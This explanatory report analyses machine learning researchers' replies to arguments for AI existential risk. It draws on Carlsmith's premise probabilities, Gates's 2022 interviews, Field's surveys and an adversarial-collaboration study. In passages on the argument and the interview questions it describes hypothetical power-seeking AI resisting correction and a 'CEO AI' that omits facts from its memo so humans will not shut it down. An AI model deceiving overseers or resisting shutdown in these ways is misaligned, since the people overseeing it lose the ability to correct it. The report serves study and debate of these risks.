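# Defensive and substantive objections in machine learning researchers' replies to AI risk arguments

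## What argument are these replies answering?

Machine learning is a branch of computer science in which programs learn from data instead of following hand-written rules. It produced the chatbots, image generators and coding assistants of the 2020s. Some philosophers and computer scientists argue that it could also produce systems that escape human control and do catastrophic harm, up to human extinction. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, lists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell among the pioneers of AI who have voiced significant concern, although he rejects a central part of the argument. Other researchers in the field dismiss the concern, often by saying that the danger is decades away, that we can just turn the system off, or that the models are only statistics.

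Some replies give a reason to think the argument fails. Others don't, and people who worry about the risk sometimes suspect that researchers give these replies because the argument threatens their life's work. To tell whether a reply answers the argument, a reader first has to know what the argument claims.

### The six steps

Writers put the case in different ways, but the core of it comes down to six claims.

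1. People will build highly capable AI.
2. It will act as an agent, making plans and carrying them out in pursuit of goals.
3. Its goals may differ from what its designers intended.
4. It would then have reason to resist correction and gain resources.
5. People may fail to notice or stop it in time.
6. So the risk deserves serious work now.

Many writers have artificial general intelligence (AGI) in mind at step 1. AGI means AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work, though definitions vary across studies.

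Step 3 rests on the alignment problem, the difficulty of making an AI system pursue what its designers intend. Developers train a modern system by rewarding behaviour they can measure, rather than writing its goals in line by line, and the measure can differ from what they want. A call centre that pays its staff by the number of calls they finish will soon have staff who hang up on customers with complicated problems. Even a well-chosen reward can fail, because a system may learn to pursue something that merely accompanied success in training. Thorstad describes a program that researchers trained to open chests with keys. It also learned to pursue the keys themselves, and where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests.

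Step 4 rests on instrumental convergence, the claim that very different goals give an agent the same intermediate aims, such as staying in operation and gaining resources. Someone going out to buy a birthday cake and someone going out to buy paint both need money and a working car. Both also have a reason not to answer the phone if the caller probably wants to cancel the errand. Most people would answer anyway because they care about more than the errand, and much of the dispute over step 4 is about whether an AI system would do the same.

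Not every argument for AI catastrophe follows these six steps. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, treat power-seeking as one of two influential arguments. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, distinguish AI that pursues its own goals from accidents and misuse, such as a small group using AI to design a pathogen. Even an excellent objection to the six steps would not address that kind of misuse.

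Versions of the control argument also differ. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct one that includes an "intelligence explosion", in which an AI system improves itself, gets better at improving itself, and rapidly leaves humans behind. None of the six steps requires such an explosion. A researcher who thinks runaway self-improvement is a fantasy has a reason to reject that version, but still has to address one in which capabilities grow slowly.

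### Carlsmith's premises and their probabilities

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) gives the fullest premise-by-premise treatment of the argument. Joseph Carlsmith wrote it at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that funds work on AI risk. He asks how likely it is that AI systems will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, meaning, roughly, an event that drastically shrinks the value of the futures open to humanity. He considers systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real power (science, strategy, engineering, persuasion), make plans, and understand what gaining power over people would let them do.

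His six premises divide the argument differently from the six steps above, and they end with the catastrophe. He calls what anyone should do about it now "a further question", so none of his premises corresponds to step 6.

Carlsmith gives each premise a probability, assuming all the earlier ones are true, and multiplies the probabilities together. In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment asked superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events, to estimate probabilities for the same premises. Carlsmith (2023) compared their estimates with his own in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*.

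| Premise, for 2070, given the ones before it | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 58% |
| Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, with very large damage (say, over $1 trillion) | 65% | 25% |
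| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six together | about 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters' final estimate is lower than Carlsmith's, but they gave the first three premises a higher combined probability, about 42% compared with his roughly 21%. Those premises are that people will be able to build these systems, will want to, and will find safe ones much harder to make. The superforecasters were more doubtful than Carlsmith that failures would become enormous and that enormous failures would become total. They also doubted that total loss of power would count as a catastrophe of this kind, which is partly a question of ethics.

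Carlsmith asks readers to treat his numbers as tentative. With low and high estimates for the premises, his total ranged from about 1% to about 40%. In a May 2022 note, he raised his overall figure to more than 10%. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), he gave a "double-digit" probability that the technology AI companies are building destroys humanity's entire future. He published no new numbers for the six premises and attached no date to this figure, so it is not a direct update of the 5%.

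Multiplying the probabilities of successive premises has known weaknesses. People find it hard to judge a late premise while imagining that all the earlier ones have come true. They are also reluctant to give probabilities as high as 99%, so each extra premise tends to lower the product. And a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false, which is why Carlsmith calls his total a lower bound. The superforecasters' median estimates for the premises multiply to about 0.2%, a fifth of the figure they gave for the argument as a whole. Some of that gap may arise because a product of medians need not equal the median of the products. But condensing the argument into two or three premises hides how many things have to go wrong.

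### Where an objection can land

The six steps form a chain. A critic can deny one of steps 1 to 5 outright, argue that a step is less likely than its defenders suppose, or accept the first five and dispute step 6.

Thorstad's paper makes a precise objection to step 4. He agrees that power would help an agent reach many different goals, but doubts it follows that many agents would pursue power, let alone pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Money would serve many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Defenders of the argument therefore have to show that AI systems would lack such restraining values. Thorstad thinks the leading attempts fail, and notes that a language model, asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up a cure for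 cancer, refuses and gives the right moral reasons. Bengio answers this kind of evidence in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* by arguing that a system that understands what people want need not do what they want. Thorstad and Bengio disagree about how far a grasp of human values shown in conversation is evidence of what a much more capable system would do with power.

Grace (2022) disputes step 2 in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, arguing that acting as an agent comes in degrees. A system might try to make a supermarket chain profitable by forecasting demand and drawing up plans, without using every conceivable means to profit. Customers might well prefer such a system, since one that stops at nothing would cause its owner problems. She also disputes step 3, arguing that an AI's goals need not match human goals perfectly. People's values already differ from one another's, and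 she says nobody knows how close a match is close enough. She presents these points as gaps in the case that someone may be able to fill.

An objection can also remove one route to disaster and leave another open. Bengio's version has a fork in it. Suppose that within ten years a medium-sized company can afford to build a superhuman system (A). Then somebody may deliberately order it to do something terrible (B), or somebody may instruct it in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned (C), and existing defences may or may not hold (D is the chance that they do). He approximates the risk as

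P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D)).

The middle term is the chance that at least one of B and C happens, if the two are independent. With invented figures of 50% for A, 20% for B, 30% for C and 90% for D, the risk is 2.2%. If a critic proved that nobody would ever give the malicious order, B would drop to zero and the risk to 1.5%. "Why would anyone ask a computer to destroy humanity?" is a fair question, but even a complete answer to it would leave most of the risk in this example.

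Someone who raises a priority objection accepts that the risk may be real but thinks other work should come first. Swoboda and colleagues examine one such objection, the Distraction Argument, according to which talk of future catastrophe draws attention away from the harms AI does today. The sceptic in Bengio's FAQ gives a different reason to wait, asking whether anyone could have worked out safety rules for aeroplanes before the Wright brothers flew. Bengio says he used to think exactly like this. A person can raise either objection and still believe all of steps 1 to 5.

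Lowering the probability of steps 1 to 5 weakens step 6 but does not settle it. Carlsmith called his own 5% estimate a "disturbingly substantive" risk. Someone who puts the figure at 1% still has to explain how much work a 1% chance of catastrophe deserves. Calling the risk "very unlikely" gives neither a probability nor a threshold for when the risk would deserve work.

### What a reply contains, and why someone gives it

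A *substantive objection* is a reply that gives a reason to doubt a specific step of the argument, whether or not the reason is correct. For example, "No machine will ever write working software" was once a substantive objection to step 1, though it was wrong.

A *non-engaging reply* gives no reason to doubt any of the six steps, whatever led someone to give it. "AI will do wonders for medicine" is an example, since a technology can cure diseases and also escape control. A single sentence can contain both engaging and non-engaging parts. Bengio's sceptic says that AI will bring immense benefits, including help against rogue AI systems. The benefits alone give no reason to doubt any step, but the help against rogue systems is a reason to doubt step 5, that people may fail to stop a dangerous system in time.

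A *defensive reply* is one that a speaker gives mainly because it protects their identity, standing or interests. The term describes only the cause of the reply, so a defensive reply can also be substantive, and it may be true or false. The speakers in this table are invented.

| | Mainly protects the speaker's identity, standing or interests | Has some other cause |
|---|---|---|
| **Gives a reason to doubt a step** | An engineer with shares in an AI company dreads regulation, and so argues that customers will pay for narrow tools and not for systems with long-term goals (step 2). | A philosopher with no money in AI argues that an agent can find power useful and still care too much about other things to seize it (step 4). |
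| **Gives no reason to doubt any step** | The head of a laboratory, stung by the idea that her life's work is dangerous, answers that the people who worry just want attention. | A retired statistician with nothing at stake remarks that AI will do wonders for medicine. |

The engineer may be right about what customers will buy. Rejecting his objection because he owns shares would be the genetic fallacy, which treats the origin of a belief as proof that it is false. His shares are a good reason to check his evidence carefully, but the check has to examine the facts about customers and products.

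People who warn of the risk also have motives. Carlsmith wrote in 2021 that concern about AI was much more common among his friends and colleagues than elsewhere, and that he expected this to bias his thinking in ways he could not fully correct. When he joined Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, he decided to accept shares for the time being and acknowledged the conflict of interest. One commenter under his post suggested that colleagues might find a warning from a shareholder more persuasive because it goes against the speaker's financial interest, but noted that outsiders often assume AI companies talk about extinction because it is good for business.

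A speaker may also give a weak reply because they have never encountered the argument, rather than to protect themselves. Somebody who knows the subject from films might say that a computer cannot hate anyone and so would have no reason to attack. None of the six steps mentions hatred, and Carlsmith states that an AI system need not feel anything like it to find harming people useful. The table groups this speaker with the retired statistician, but five minutes' explanation might lead this speaker to a much better objection or a change of mind, while it would probably do little for the offended head of the laboratory. Unfamiliarity is also easier to study than self-protection, because researchers can report in a survey whether they have heard of instrumental convergence, whereas people are poor judges of their own motives.

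## What do AI researchers say when they are interviewed about the risk?

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford University, put parts of the risk argument to 97 AI researchers in separate video calls of 40 to 60 minutes. The interviews are dated, since they took place before ChatGPT was released, and Gates's usual example of recent progress was GPT-3, a language model that could write passable text, translate a little and do some coding. But the calls were long enough for researchers to explain why they rejected an argument, and occasionally to change their minds.

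### Whom Gates interviewed, and what Gates asked

According to *Interviews*, the project's website, Gates picked 92 of the 97 interviewees at random from people who had submitted papers in 2021 to NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine learning conferences. The other five were recommended, and Gates (2022) noted in *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* that they had thought about alignment "uncommonly much". The median age of the 97 was about 30, 38 were doctoral students, and 21 worked purely in industry, so the replies come mainly from academics early in their careers, not from heads of laboratories.

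The invitation asked how researchers saw AI and the future of the field but did not mention AI safety, which should have kept out some people who would have come only to argue about it. Gates recalled that the response rate for the conference sample was under 5%, and thought it favoured friendly, sociable people who had time and wanted to talk, help, or earn the fee. Although the names were chosen at random, a response rate that low would mean the interviewees were not a random sample.

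Gates asked three main questions, starting with whether and when AI systems would have the cognitive abilities to replace all current human jobs, for example as a "CEO AI" or a "scientist AI". In the interviews, "AGI" referred loosely to such systems.

Gates then asked people to imagine telling the CEO AI to maximise profit without exploiting anyone or running out of money, and asked whether they agreed that such systems "will fail to optimize exactly what their designers intended" and that this is dangerous. This question adds a judgement about danger to step 3.

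Gates's last question was about the argument that highly intelligent systems would have an incentive to make sure they are "not shut off or limited in pursuing their goals", and that this too is dangerous. In the example for this question, the CEO AI needs human approval for its big plans and has to describe them in a one-page memo. It notices that people shut it down when the memo contains certain facts, so it leaves those facts out, even though nobody gave it a survival instinct. The example covers the part of step 4 about resisting correction, and it also illustrates how people might fail to notice (step 5).

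Both arguments combine a prediction with a judgement about danger, and a person can accept one without the other. When Gates later put the shutdown question to an audience at Stanford, one person typed, "Yes, on the incentive, unsure of the danger." The word "exactly" also makes it easy to reply that alignment need not be exact, an objection that a more modest version of the claim might never have provoked.

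### What the 97 answered

In the interviews, 75% said at some point that AGI would come, and 22% said only that it never would. Nine people said both and are counted in the 75%. Gates's colleagues checked four of those nine and found that they had denied AGI would come before they estimated a date for it, so some of them may have changed their minds during the interview.

Among the 73 people who expected AGI, 32% put it within 50 years, 40% between 50 and 200 years away, and 18% more than 200 years away, while 28% gave a very wide range. The figures exceed 100% because some people gave several answers. People who said "never" most often explained that they could not see AGI coming from current progress.

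Fifty-five people called the alignment argument valid at some point, 40 never did, and two gave no answer. The scoring was generous, since calling it valid once in the hour was enough. By the same standard, 58 people called the argument invalid, so at least 18 did both. The split on the shutdown argument was similar, with 55 calling it valid at some point, 36 never doing so, and six giving no answer. At least 15 people called it both valid and invalid in the same interview.

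In *Risks from Advanced AI (June 2022)*, a talk given before the analysis was finished, Gates (2022) described researchers as much less willing to accept the shutdown argument than the alignment argument. The final tallies show no such gap.

People who rejected the alignment argument gave these reasons most often, in the order in which Gates's colleagues list them:

1. Developers will solve the problem in the normal course of building AI.
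2. Humans have alignment problems too.
3. People will test systems, catch the faults and add safeguards before release.
4. Nobody will write the system's objective in a way that causes the problem.
5. Alignment need not be perfect.

All five replies at least point to an identifiable step, but some give much more of a reason than others. "We will test it first" names a method, and one can ask whether it would work on a system that behaves well because it is being tested. "It will get solved along the way" is only a forecast until the speaker says who will solve it and why they will manage it in time. Gates called that reply "a point of confusion". Its label may also top the list partly because it covered a very mixed set of remarks.

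One objection compares AI systems with humans, who pursue conflicting aims and sometimes do terrible things, yet civilisation has so far survived them. This limits the danger if AI systems resemble people in power and outlook. Gates answered that most people have little power, and that humans share a biology and much of their culture, whereas an AI system could have far more alien values.

Interviewees most often replied to the shutdown argument that nobody would design the loss function (the formula that scores a system's errors in training) that way, or that people or other AI systems would keep watch. Gates also heard that people could physically stop the machine, that they could avoid telling it that it could be shut down, and that nobody can predict how future systems will fail until those systems are closer. Some said that AI would not become conscious, but this gives no reason to doubt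 step 4, because the CEO AI can trim its memo without being conscious.

Seventeen people thought misuse was a bigger problem than AI with the wrong goals, and 11 thought other large-scale risks were more dangerous. Russia invaded Ukraine during the interview period, and Gates suspected that the news had made people think more about nuclear war. By themselves, both objections are about which risks should take priority. Seven others said they would need to know what kind of AGI people were building before they could work on making it safe.

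The answers also varied by specialism. Among computer vision researchers, 57% never called the alignment argument valid, compared with 18% of those working on safety, privacy, fairness and similar topics. People who accepted both arguments had notably higher h-indices, a measure of how often other researchers cite someone's papers, which counts against the assumption that only marginal researchers take the argument seriously. But each specialism had only a dozen or two people, and Gates's colleagues compared so many things that chance alone would produce some striking differences.

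### Two interviews up close

Tallies don't show how mixed one person's views can be. On 24 March 2022 Gates interviewed a computational neuroscientist, whose transcript appears as *Interview with cvgig*. The neuroscientist agreed that AI capabilities were growing exponentially but warned that "the beginning of any form of saturating function is an exponential", meaning that growth can look exponential at first even if it will later level off. The neuroscientist thought general AI was more than 50 years off, too far away to estimate well.

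The same person answered the alignment argument with "Oh, I completely agree", saying that no society or company would ever settle on what the objective should be. On shutdown, they thought everything depended on the objective, and found it "pretty ridiculous" that anyone would have a robot CEO maximise profit instead of people's happiness. They conceded that even a kinder objective could go wrong in many ways in a large system. When Gates asked what would lead them to work on long-term risks, they said they did not think their field contributed much to the problem. They had their own interests and priorities, and working on these risks was "something to get to eventually".

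This person doubts the timing of step 1, fully accepts step 3, has a good deal of sympathy for step 4, and raises a priority objection at step 6, so it would be hard to classify them as either a "sceptic" or a "believer".

The neuroscientist also speculated about motives on both sides, saying that people with a lot of money in AI, such as Elon Musk, would naturally say that more money will lead to general AI. The neuroscientist doubted that simply making models bigger would be enough, and volunteered that they did not want to do such work, "which is maybe biasing my response". That preference may well have biased the answer, but whether progress from larger models levels off still depends on the technology.

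Readers of the first transcripts picked out another interviewee, labelled "7ujun", who dismissed one line of questioning about the future as "more of a sociological question than it is a technical question" because the meaning of "AI" had changed so much over 50 years. The meaning has changed, but a system that can run a company is equally capable whatever it is called. Later, the same interviewee made a sharp objection to step 2, arguing that GPT-3 had learned from the writing of an enormous number of people and so behaved less like one agent than like a crowd of personalities. The interviewee asked how far, if one of them wanted to kill everybody, the others would "interfere with its ability to create and execute plans". One reader replied that such incoherence also makes a system less useful, so developers will presumably train it away. The objection fitted GPT-3 well, but how well it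 applies to later systems depends on whether that reader was right.

### Whether the conversations changed anyone

Gates emailed 86 of the interviewees at the end of July 2022, and 82 replied. Of those, 51% said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it led them to do something new in their work.

The question about beliefs allowed only a yes or a no, so the answers don't show which way beliefs changed. Among those who had called the alignment argument valid, 45% reported a lasting effect. For everyone else, the figure works out to about 60%. Some doubters may have been persuaded, while others may just have found the subject interesting or come away with better reasons for their doubts.

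During the interviews, 13 people said they might be interested in alignment research under certain conditions, such as learning more or having a specific problem to work on. None of them later reported a new action. The 12 people who did report one had all either turned the idea down or given no answer to it. Interest expressed on a video call seems to be a poor guide to what someone will do next, though with numbers this small the pattern could be chance.

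The interviews also had no comparison group, and Gates was not a neutral interviewer. Gates belonged to the alignment community, argued back when people objected, and wrote that friendliness and status probably helped the conversations. An interviewer who dismissed the risk might have had a different lasting effect on people.

### How far to trust the numbers

One person, who knew what the study was about, did most of the labelling of interviewees' remarks. Gates corrected some of the labels but did not check them all. The remarks were ambiguous enough that another reader could easily have sorted them differently.

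The data also has non-random gaps. Gates tended not to ask about working on alignment if a person thought AGI would never happen or rejected the arguments, so as not to frustrate them. Only 55 people have an answer to that question. Gates also tended not to ask people whether they had changed their minds if they seemed very unlikely to have done so. Of the 58 people with an answer, 24 (41%) said yes. If none of the remaining 39 had changed their minds, the share among all 97 would be about a quarter.

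These problems matter a great deal for the percentages, since it is uncertain whether 55 or 45 people found an argument valid. They matter much less for the replies themselves, because researchers did say "we'll test it first."

### Interviews in 2025

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, report on 25 interviews from August and September 2025, also lasting 40 to 60 minutes. They asked a narrower set of questions, about AI systems that do AI research and whether this could lead to an intelligence explosion.

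Of the 182 researchers invited, 25 agreed to be interviewed, or about one in seven. Seven of them were found through papers on the subject, eight through conference workshops, and ten through recommendations and personal contacts. Seven participants worked at leading AI companies, four had done so before, and nine were academics.

Twenty of the 25 participants named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The most common reason, given in 18 interviews, was that it would make all the other dangers worse. "It just speeds up other threat models," one participant said. In 17 interviews, participants feared that AI would develop faster than anyone could understand or control it, which is close to step 5. Six worried that whoever automated research first would gain too much power, a danger that would remain even if the AI did exactly what the people in charge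 of it wanted.

Only two participants clearly dismissed the idea that AI systems could improve themselves in this way. A larger group, mostly academics, did not rule it out but was not very worried. Participants raised doubts about explosive growth in 16 interviews, largely on technical grounds. They named a shortage of computing power as a possible limit in 11 interviews and a shortage of good data in five.

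The most developed objection concerned research judgement. Fifteen participants distinguished carrying out research from having good ideas, and many expected the latter to be harder for machines. A doctoral student argued that good ideas are hard even to recognise, since "there's no way you can predict this is a paradigm shifting idea" beforehand. If nobody can score ideas quickly, it is difficult to train a system to produce better ones. Two participants similarly said that AI can already generate plenty of ideas and that the hard part is throwing out the bad ones.

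These are substantive objections to the idea that progress will be very rapid. They weaken the six steps less, because none of the steps depends on that idea. A researcher at one of the AI companies expected change to be gradual and visible. That would give people more time to notice a problem at step 5, but it would not make step 3 or step 4 false.

Field and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their method. They did not choose participants at random, and Field alone devised the categories for what people said. They used the AI model Claude to sort the transcripts for the charts, including the one on how seriously participants took the risk.

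The two studies cannot show that researchers' views changed between 2022 and 2025, because they sampled different groups. In 2022 about a fifth of Gates's interviewees said AGI would never come, and three years later only two of the 25 people interviewed by Field and colleagues dismissed self-improving AI. Gates wrote to people who had submitted a paper on any topic to a big conference. Field and colleagues looked for people who worked at leading companies or had published on self-improving AI, then asked them who else had thought deeply about it. They also used contacts from MATS, an AI alignment training programme that paid for the study. A group chosen this way would probably have sounded more engaged than Gates's sample in 2022 too.

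The questions were different as well. The same person can give different answers to "Will AGI ever exist?" and "Could AI speed up AI research?" on the same day. Opinion may well have shifted, given how much AI changed in those three years. Measuring any shift would require recruiting two samples in the same way and asking both the same questions.

Other interview studies are smaller or have a different focus. Field and colleagues mention two, in which Owen spoke to eight researchers and Leibowich, Jurkovic and Davidson spoke to five, mainly about bottlenecks and forecasts. *AI Safety Arguments* describes Lukas Trötzmüller's interviews with 22 people from effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI risk is common. He chose them because they were sceptics. Their objections are less likely to come from unfamiliarity with the argument.

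### The replies that recur

Most of the researchers' objections to the argument fall into six groups. Gates paraphrased many of the replies, but "only statistics" is this report's own label for the claims that machines lack something essential that people have.

| Reply | Forms it took in the interviews | What it disputes |
|---|---|---|
| "It is decades away" | AGI will never come, or needs a new paradigm first; it is too early to know how such systems would fail | Step 1, or only step 6 if the speaker means that the work can wait |
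| "We can just turn it off" | People will physically stop it, have it watched, or not tell it that shutdown is possible; society will see the danger and halt development | Steps 4 and 5 |
| "Models are only statistics" | Machines lack creativity, a body, consciousness or something special in human biology; GPT-3 is a crowd and not an agent | Steps 1 and 2, if the missing thing is necessary for ability or for pursuing goals |
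| "Developers will fix it" | Normal progress will solve it; tests will catch it; nobody will write the objective that way; alignment need not be perfect | Steps 3, 4 and 5 |
| "Other problems matter more" | Misuse, nuclear war, and the safety of present-day systems | Step 6 |
| "This is science fiction" | "This is not a Terminator situation"; the public is frightened of the wrong thing | No step, unless the speaker adds a reason |

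## Do sceptical researchers know the argument they reject?

Ignorance is the simplest explanation for a weak reply. A researcher who knows the risk argument only from films or headlines can hardly say which step of it is wrong. People who worry about the risk have reason to like this explanation, because it implies that sceptics would change their minds if they read more. If the explanation is right, sceptics should know less about the argument than worried people do, and sceptics who study it should become more worried.

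### Nine statements and 111 experts

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning. Field emailed about 1,090 people, most of whom had published at the NeurIPS conference, and roughly one in ten responded. Most of the safety researchers came from a Cambridge fellowship programme that also funded the survey.

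Field wanted to test objections that researchers make, so he drew the survey statements from 42 of Gates's interviews. The AI model Claude extracted the main objections from the transcripts, and Field turned the top nine into statements for respondents to rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Some are worded so that agreement signals concern. In the survey, AGI meant AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

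| Statement (some shortened) | Share who agreed | Average, safety researchers | Average, academics | Average, industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs, now or in future, may have welfare we should care about | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
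| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows important progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

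Of the sample, 43% thought the risks were overstated and 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. The two views are consistent, since someone can think a danger is exaggerated and still want competent people to look into it.

Respondents who expected AI systems to be tools without goals were more likely to think that the risks are overstated and that we can always turn the systems off, and they tended to want AGI sooner. Those who expected drives for self-preservation to emerge were more likely to say that researchers should be concerned. Field describes these outlooks as two distinct worldviews, "AI as a controllable tool" and "AI as an uncontrollable agent".

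The evidence is too weak to divide the experts into two camps. Field linked two statements if their correlation reached 0.25, which is enough to show that the answers tend to go together, but many people could still mix them. The neuroscientist in Gates's interviews, who doubted the timing of AGI but fully accepted the alignment problem, would fit neither camp.

### What the respondents had heard of

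Field also asked how well people knew certain terms. A third of them had never heard of the alignment problem or had only heard of it. The figure was 58% for scalable oversight, which means methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, and 63% for instrumental convergence. Only 21% knew instrumental convergence fairly well or well. (Field's abstract gives 21% as the share who had "heard of" it, but that doesn't match the results in the body of the paper.)

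So most of these experts barely knew the name of the idea behind step 4, that an AI system would have reason to resist correction and gain resources. But 51% expected drives for self-preservation and control to emerge, so at least one respondent in seven accepted something close to step 4 while hardly knowing the term for it. And 43% were just as unfamiliar with "empirical risk minimization", the textbook name for fitting a model by reducing its average error on the training data, which many of them presumably do in their work.

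Researchers who were more familiar with AI safety concepts gave fewer dismissive answers. Among people who knew scalable oversight fairly well or well, 15% agreed that we can always turn AI systems off, compared with 41% of everyone else. People who knew instrumental convergence were less likely to think that future AIs will be tools without goals (29% compared with 41%). They were also less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated (correlation −0.23).

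Field's conclusion calls the link between unfamiliarity and low concern strong, but a correlation of −0.23 is weak. Its square is about 0.05, so differences in familiarity account statistically for about 5% of the variation in that answer. Even the larger gap on whether we can always turn systems off leaves a lot unexplained, because 59% of the people less familiar with scalable oversight did not agree that we can.

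### Did the reading cause the concern?

A few people may account for much of the pattern. Safety researchers made up about 9% of the sample, and their job involves both knowing the terms and worrying about the risk. Their averages in the table are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them rated the statements. Their average for the statement that we can always turn AI systems off was 1.29, so none of those seven can have agreed with it.

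Field did not report the results without the safety researchers, but the published figures allow a rough estimate. Between 20 and 26 people knew scalable oversight fairly well or well, depending on how many answered, and three or four of them agreed about turning systems off. If all seven safety researchers were in that group, leaving them out would raise the 15% to between 21% and 23%. That is still well below 41%, although it would depend on the answers of three or four people. The correlation of −0.23 looks more fragile, because if the seven knew instrumental convergence at least fairly well, the difference between them and everyone else could account for at least half of it.

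The survey also doesn't show whether researchers began to worry before or after they learned about instrumental convergence. Reading about it might make someone worry, but someone who already worries is more likely to read about it, and few people will come across the term while working on computer vision. The survey is equally compatible with this explanation and with Field's suggestion that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement.

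An audience survey at Harvard shows how much the answer can depend on who is surveyed. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports responses from before and after a talk by Nate Soares, co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Of the 89 people who answered both times, 64 came from outside academia. Before the talk, people who had heard a lot about the argument did not give significantly higher estimates of the risk than those who had heard little. If familiarity alone made people worry, their estimates should already have been higher.

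After about an hour of talk and discussion, nine of the 15 people who had known only a little raised their estimates and none lowered them. Among the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. The newcomers' shift fits the unfamiliarity explanation. But they had chosen to attend a talk about human extinction, there was no comparison group, and the speaker was one of the two people who measured his effect on the audience. A persuasive advocate can change a newcomer's mind in an hour, but we can't infer from this what the newcomer would think after hearing the best replies.

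### Five minutes of reading

Field's survey included a small experiment that avoids the problem of researchers choosing what they read. Software randomly assigned each respondent one of four short texts, and respondents rated the nine statements before and after reading it. The texts were a piece by Stuart Russell on the alignment problem, Bill Joy's warning about dangerous technologies (mostly ones other than AI), Leopold Aschenbrenner's vivid scenario of rapid AI progress and, for comparison, a *WIRED* article about AI that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction.

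Answers moved slightly towards concern, but Field found no statistically significant effect. Russell's text got the best reception, though it didn't clearly change more minds than the others.

The experiment was too small to rule out a moderate effect. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 for each text, and the reading took less than five minutes. Field says people may have been defensive, but someone who had heard the case before, or who had a good reason to reject it, would also have kept their view. One respondent complained that the text offered "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Another objected to people who "extrapolate naively from a graph", and pointed out that a trend can level off. The second objection at least gives a reason to doubt a forecast, even if the respondent was defensive.

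### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute gave two opposed groups far more time. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes the project as an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why.

Eleven of the study's 22 participants were sceptics, of whom nine were superforecasters and two were specialists in a relevant field. The other 11 were worried about AI, and most were safety researchers or generalist researchers who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, made the initial recommendations for the worried group.

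The sceptics read a series of essays on why this century may be the most important in history, along with other material on AI risk. Most of them also attended question sessions with specialists. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, where they tried to summarise each other's views. Participants also argued in writing on an online forum. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on these activities, compared with 31 hours for the median concerned participant.

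Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse that keeps the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. The definition is narrower than Carlsmith's because it excludes cases where humanity loses all its power to AI but neither goes extinct nor collapses in this way.

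| Median estimate | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned participants | 25% | 20% |

About four-fifths of the gap in percentage points remained, and the concerned group's final estimate was still more than 150 times the sceptics'. The arguments may not have caused even this narrowing. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because governments and the public were taking AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4.

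At the end, participants listed the best arguments on each side, and their lists matched well. The sceptics could explain that alignment is technically hard, that capabilities were improving quickly, that companies have incentives to be careless, and that instrumental convergence may be likely. One sceptic, putting the other side's case, wrote that the sceptics had given "no convincing argument" for ignoring instrumental convergence.

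This evidence is limited because Rosenberg and colleagues judged the match themselves and did not ask participants whether the other side had understood them. Some participants volunteered that it hadn't. Listing an argument's main points is also a fairly weak test, since people can pass it without ever having felt the argument's force, but it is much more demanding than having heard of instrumental convergence.

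### What they still disagreed about

The two groups largely agreed about step 1. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. They disagreed about what would happen next. Sceptics thought that AI systems could have an enormous range of goals, few of which would require killing everyone, and that people would respond as dangers became visible. They also thought it would be very hard to kill every human. Concerned participants replied that many harmless-sounding goals could give a system reason to take resources that humans need.

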